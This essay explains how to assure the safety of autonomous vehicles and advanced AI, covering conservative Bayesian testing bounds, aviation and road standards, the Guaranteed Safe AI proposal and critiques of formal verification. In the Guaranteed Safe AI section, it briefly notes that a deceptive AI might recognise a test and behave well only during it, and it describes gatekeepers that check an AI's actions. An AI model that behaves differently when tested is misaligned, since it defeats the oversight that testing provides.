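Conservative Bayesian inference combines operating records with earlier evidence, such as proofs. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution over the unknown failure rate, and when few or no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask engineers only for beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Many priors fit that statement (together they form a credal set), and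 the method reports the result for the worst of them.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be a higher rate that the safety case must rule out. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior puts all good systems exactly at ε, where they are as bad as the belief allows, and all bad systems just above p, where they are hardest to detect.

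For a self-driving car, p could be the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε a hundredth of that. If engineers start out 90% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, they need about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out 50% confident, they need 273 million miles, almost the same as the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong prior confidence could make the required testing feasible.

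A single death changes this. Zhao and colleagues also set a floor on the failure rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does, and suggest 10^−15 per mile as an example. With that floor and a prior confidence of 90%, the required distance after one death rises to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the ordinary bound without a prior. The worst prior now puts the good cars at the floor, where a death is so unlikely that seeing one is strong evidence that the car is bad. Engineers could make the result less pessimistic by justifying a higher floor.

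*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a given future period. This probability is often closer to what an operator needs than confidence in a failure rate.

A proof can enter the calculation through θ, the prior confidence in the system's safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. For neural network controllers, this record is short, and it is mixed because some of the verified racing cars crashed. A prior confidence of 90% would therefore need support from other parts of the design, such as a simple, conventionally verified safety system that can stop the vehicle.

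### A reliability argument for a learned component

Dong and Huang (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, present a reliability argument for classifiers. Their method divides the input space into small cells and estimates two numbers for each. The first is the probability w_i that an input in use falls into cell i, which comes from the operational profile, a description of how often different inputs occur. The second is the share r_i of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies, which comes from checks of local robustness. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

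Σ w_i r_i.

The camera example has the same structure, with three conditions in place of thousands of cells. Dong and Huang's approach could likewise use a credal set instead of a single operational profile, without repeating the robustness checks.

Their safety argument divides a target for the whole vehicle into requirements for each component, and the sum above supports the claim about the classifier. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. The estimate depends on how accurate the operational profile is, and engineers have to learn that profile from data. The estimate also covers only one classification at a time, so the safety case needs a further argument about how the vehicle responds to a mistake.

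### Aviation guidance

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, but not a neural network that flies an aircraft without supervision. EASA's 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization distinguishes four levels of AI, from background data processing to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

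Under this guidance, developers describe the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and show that their data represent it. The system must also check during use that its inputs stay inside the domain. Developers may, but need not, use formal methods to show that a network is stable under small input changes. The guidance also asks for numerical bounds on how well a network generalises beyond its training data. Such bounds usually assume that the distribution stays the same, so a distributionally robust bound would be stronger evidence if developers could justify its credal set.

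EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would support the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. A probability bound would not meet this objection, because it limits how often a network fails without explaining any single decision.

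The main technical standard for learned components in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The draft sets out a development process for learned components, including a defined operating domain for each one, but its requirements on verification and monitoring could still change.

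The same committee plans a separate analysis of gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027. Reinforcement learning produced many of the controllers discussed above, including those of the racing cars, so the first edition is unlikely to give their developers a complete route to certification.

### Road-vehicle guidance

Three published documents cover road vehicles:

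- **ISO 21448** (2022) deals with hazards that arise without any broken part, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian in low sun. Developers define the operational design domain, search for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk meets a stated criterion. They must also watch for new hazards after release.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) applies this approach and conventional functional safety to AI components. It asks for an assurance argument that covers requirements, training data, testing and behaviour in use. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must later review.
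- **UL 4600** (first edition 2020, third edition 2023) sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. It prescribes neither a technology nor a particular test. Developers must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements in use that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

None of the three requires formal proof, and no published document among the five appears to name a distributionally robust bound as accepted evidence. A developer could still submit such a bound under UL 4600, which leaves the choice of evidence open, or use it to support the risk criterion in ISO 21448. In either case, the assessor would probably ask why the credal set is large enough and how the developer would notice a condition outside it. The safety performance indicators could track whether conditions stay within the set if the developer defined its limits by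 things the vehicle can measure, such as how often LiDAR rays go missing.

### Extending the guarantees to advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose similar guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a steering network. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, partly because a deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well only during it. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does.

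The formal definition includes imprecise probability. Given a state and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which may be a credal set. This is the same kind of object as K(s, a) in an interval Markov decision process. The set lets the model represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a single probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list the ways a person might behave and that the verifier check the specification for all of them. A model that predicted people accurately would itself be a very advanced AI and probably impossible to interpret. A broader list makes the world model more trustworthy but can make a useful AI impossible to verify. For example, a car could hardly move if it had to be safe whatever pedestrians did.

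ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The 2024 plan was to show that AI could manage systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

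ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. It cancelled a planned £18 million for specialised machine learning and moved the money to these tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, although existing projects will finish. Imprecise probabilistic models remain a research goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027 and its main demonstrations will now concern software.

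Software is a more promising place to start because engineers can specify much of it exactly. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. NASA's engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof covered only errors in the code. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer, but not to guarantee that they never crash.

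For biological risks, Dickson points out that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving that does not require simulating the human body. But they also propose checking that the risk from any given DNA sequence stays below a bound, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that proposal.

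Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is correct, but for ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps it guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. To guarantee 99% over the same 1,000 steps, someone would have to justify an ε of about 0.00001.

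The second reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate enough models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model must cover every harmful effect of every plan it approves.

Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is probably their best reply, since an assessor can challenge a written assumption more easily than a hidden one. It is a reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the resulting number is trustworthy. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather study specific threats directly.

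*Epistemic Traps* (2026) similarly objects that an AI's policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if every model the AI considers is wrong in an important way. In the terms used here, the true distribution lies outside the credal set. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that formal modelling can narrow the gap between model and world but cannot prove that the gap is closed, because any formal description of the world is another model. It makes an exception when both the environment and the requirements have explicit limits. A firewall may come close to meeting this condition, but a public road does not.

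### Can anyone specify harm?

For a car, a useful specification can be as simple as "do not hit anything", but general-purpose AI would need a broader definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level for that situation and a different action would have led to a better outcome. For example, a car that swerves and injures a cyclist causes harm if braking would have injured nobody, but not if every available action would have caused the same injury.

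The definition depends on who sets the default and how they rank outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model. They also warn that an AI can satisfy a simple proxy for harm, such as a list of forbidden words, and still do damage.

Indirect harm is even harder to specify. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but asks how anyone could prove that its harmless-looking requests will not trigger an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, told another commenter that his own aim is to protect infrastructure. In the database example, that would mean designing the server so that attackers of a specified kind provably cannot break it. This approach makes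 the specification manageable, but it protects only the systems that engineers have rebuilt and leaves open how to verify a general-purpose AI.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Omohundro also argued in 2024 that AI would soon make proofs fast and cheap, and expected AI to reach the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026. AI systems have since passed that level. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help nearly as much with modelling and specification.

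In the safety-case example, even a perfect proof would lower the overall failure bound only from 0.0101 to 0.01, because the 1% doubt about the assumptions would remain. Faster proofs help more if engineers use them to verify a controller against a wider set of models. The proof for the racing car with reflections took about 25,000 hours of computing for one pattern of missing rays. If AI could find such proofs much faster, engineers could cover many patterns and repeat the proof after every retraining. One promising technique is to have AI search for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which can be hard to find but is much easier to check.

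As Ammann notes, trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. AI can also help examine them, for instance by proposing failure conditions that the engineers missed. Engineers still need data from real roads to confirm how often those conditions occur there.

Proofs that take little compute also create a new risk if developers use them to search through many controllers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are safe and all 10 pass verification. If an error in the model lets 1% of the other 990 pass as well, about half of the approved controllers are unsafe, even though every proof is correct. Developers who select controllers this way would need to test the approved ones on hardware before relying heavily on the proofs in a safety case.
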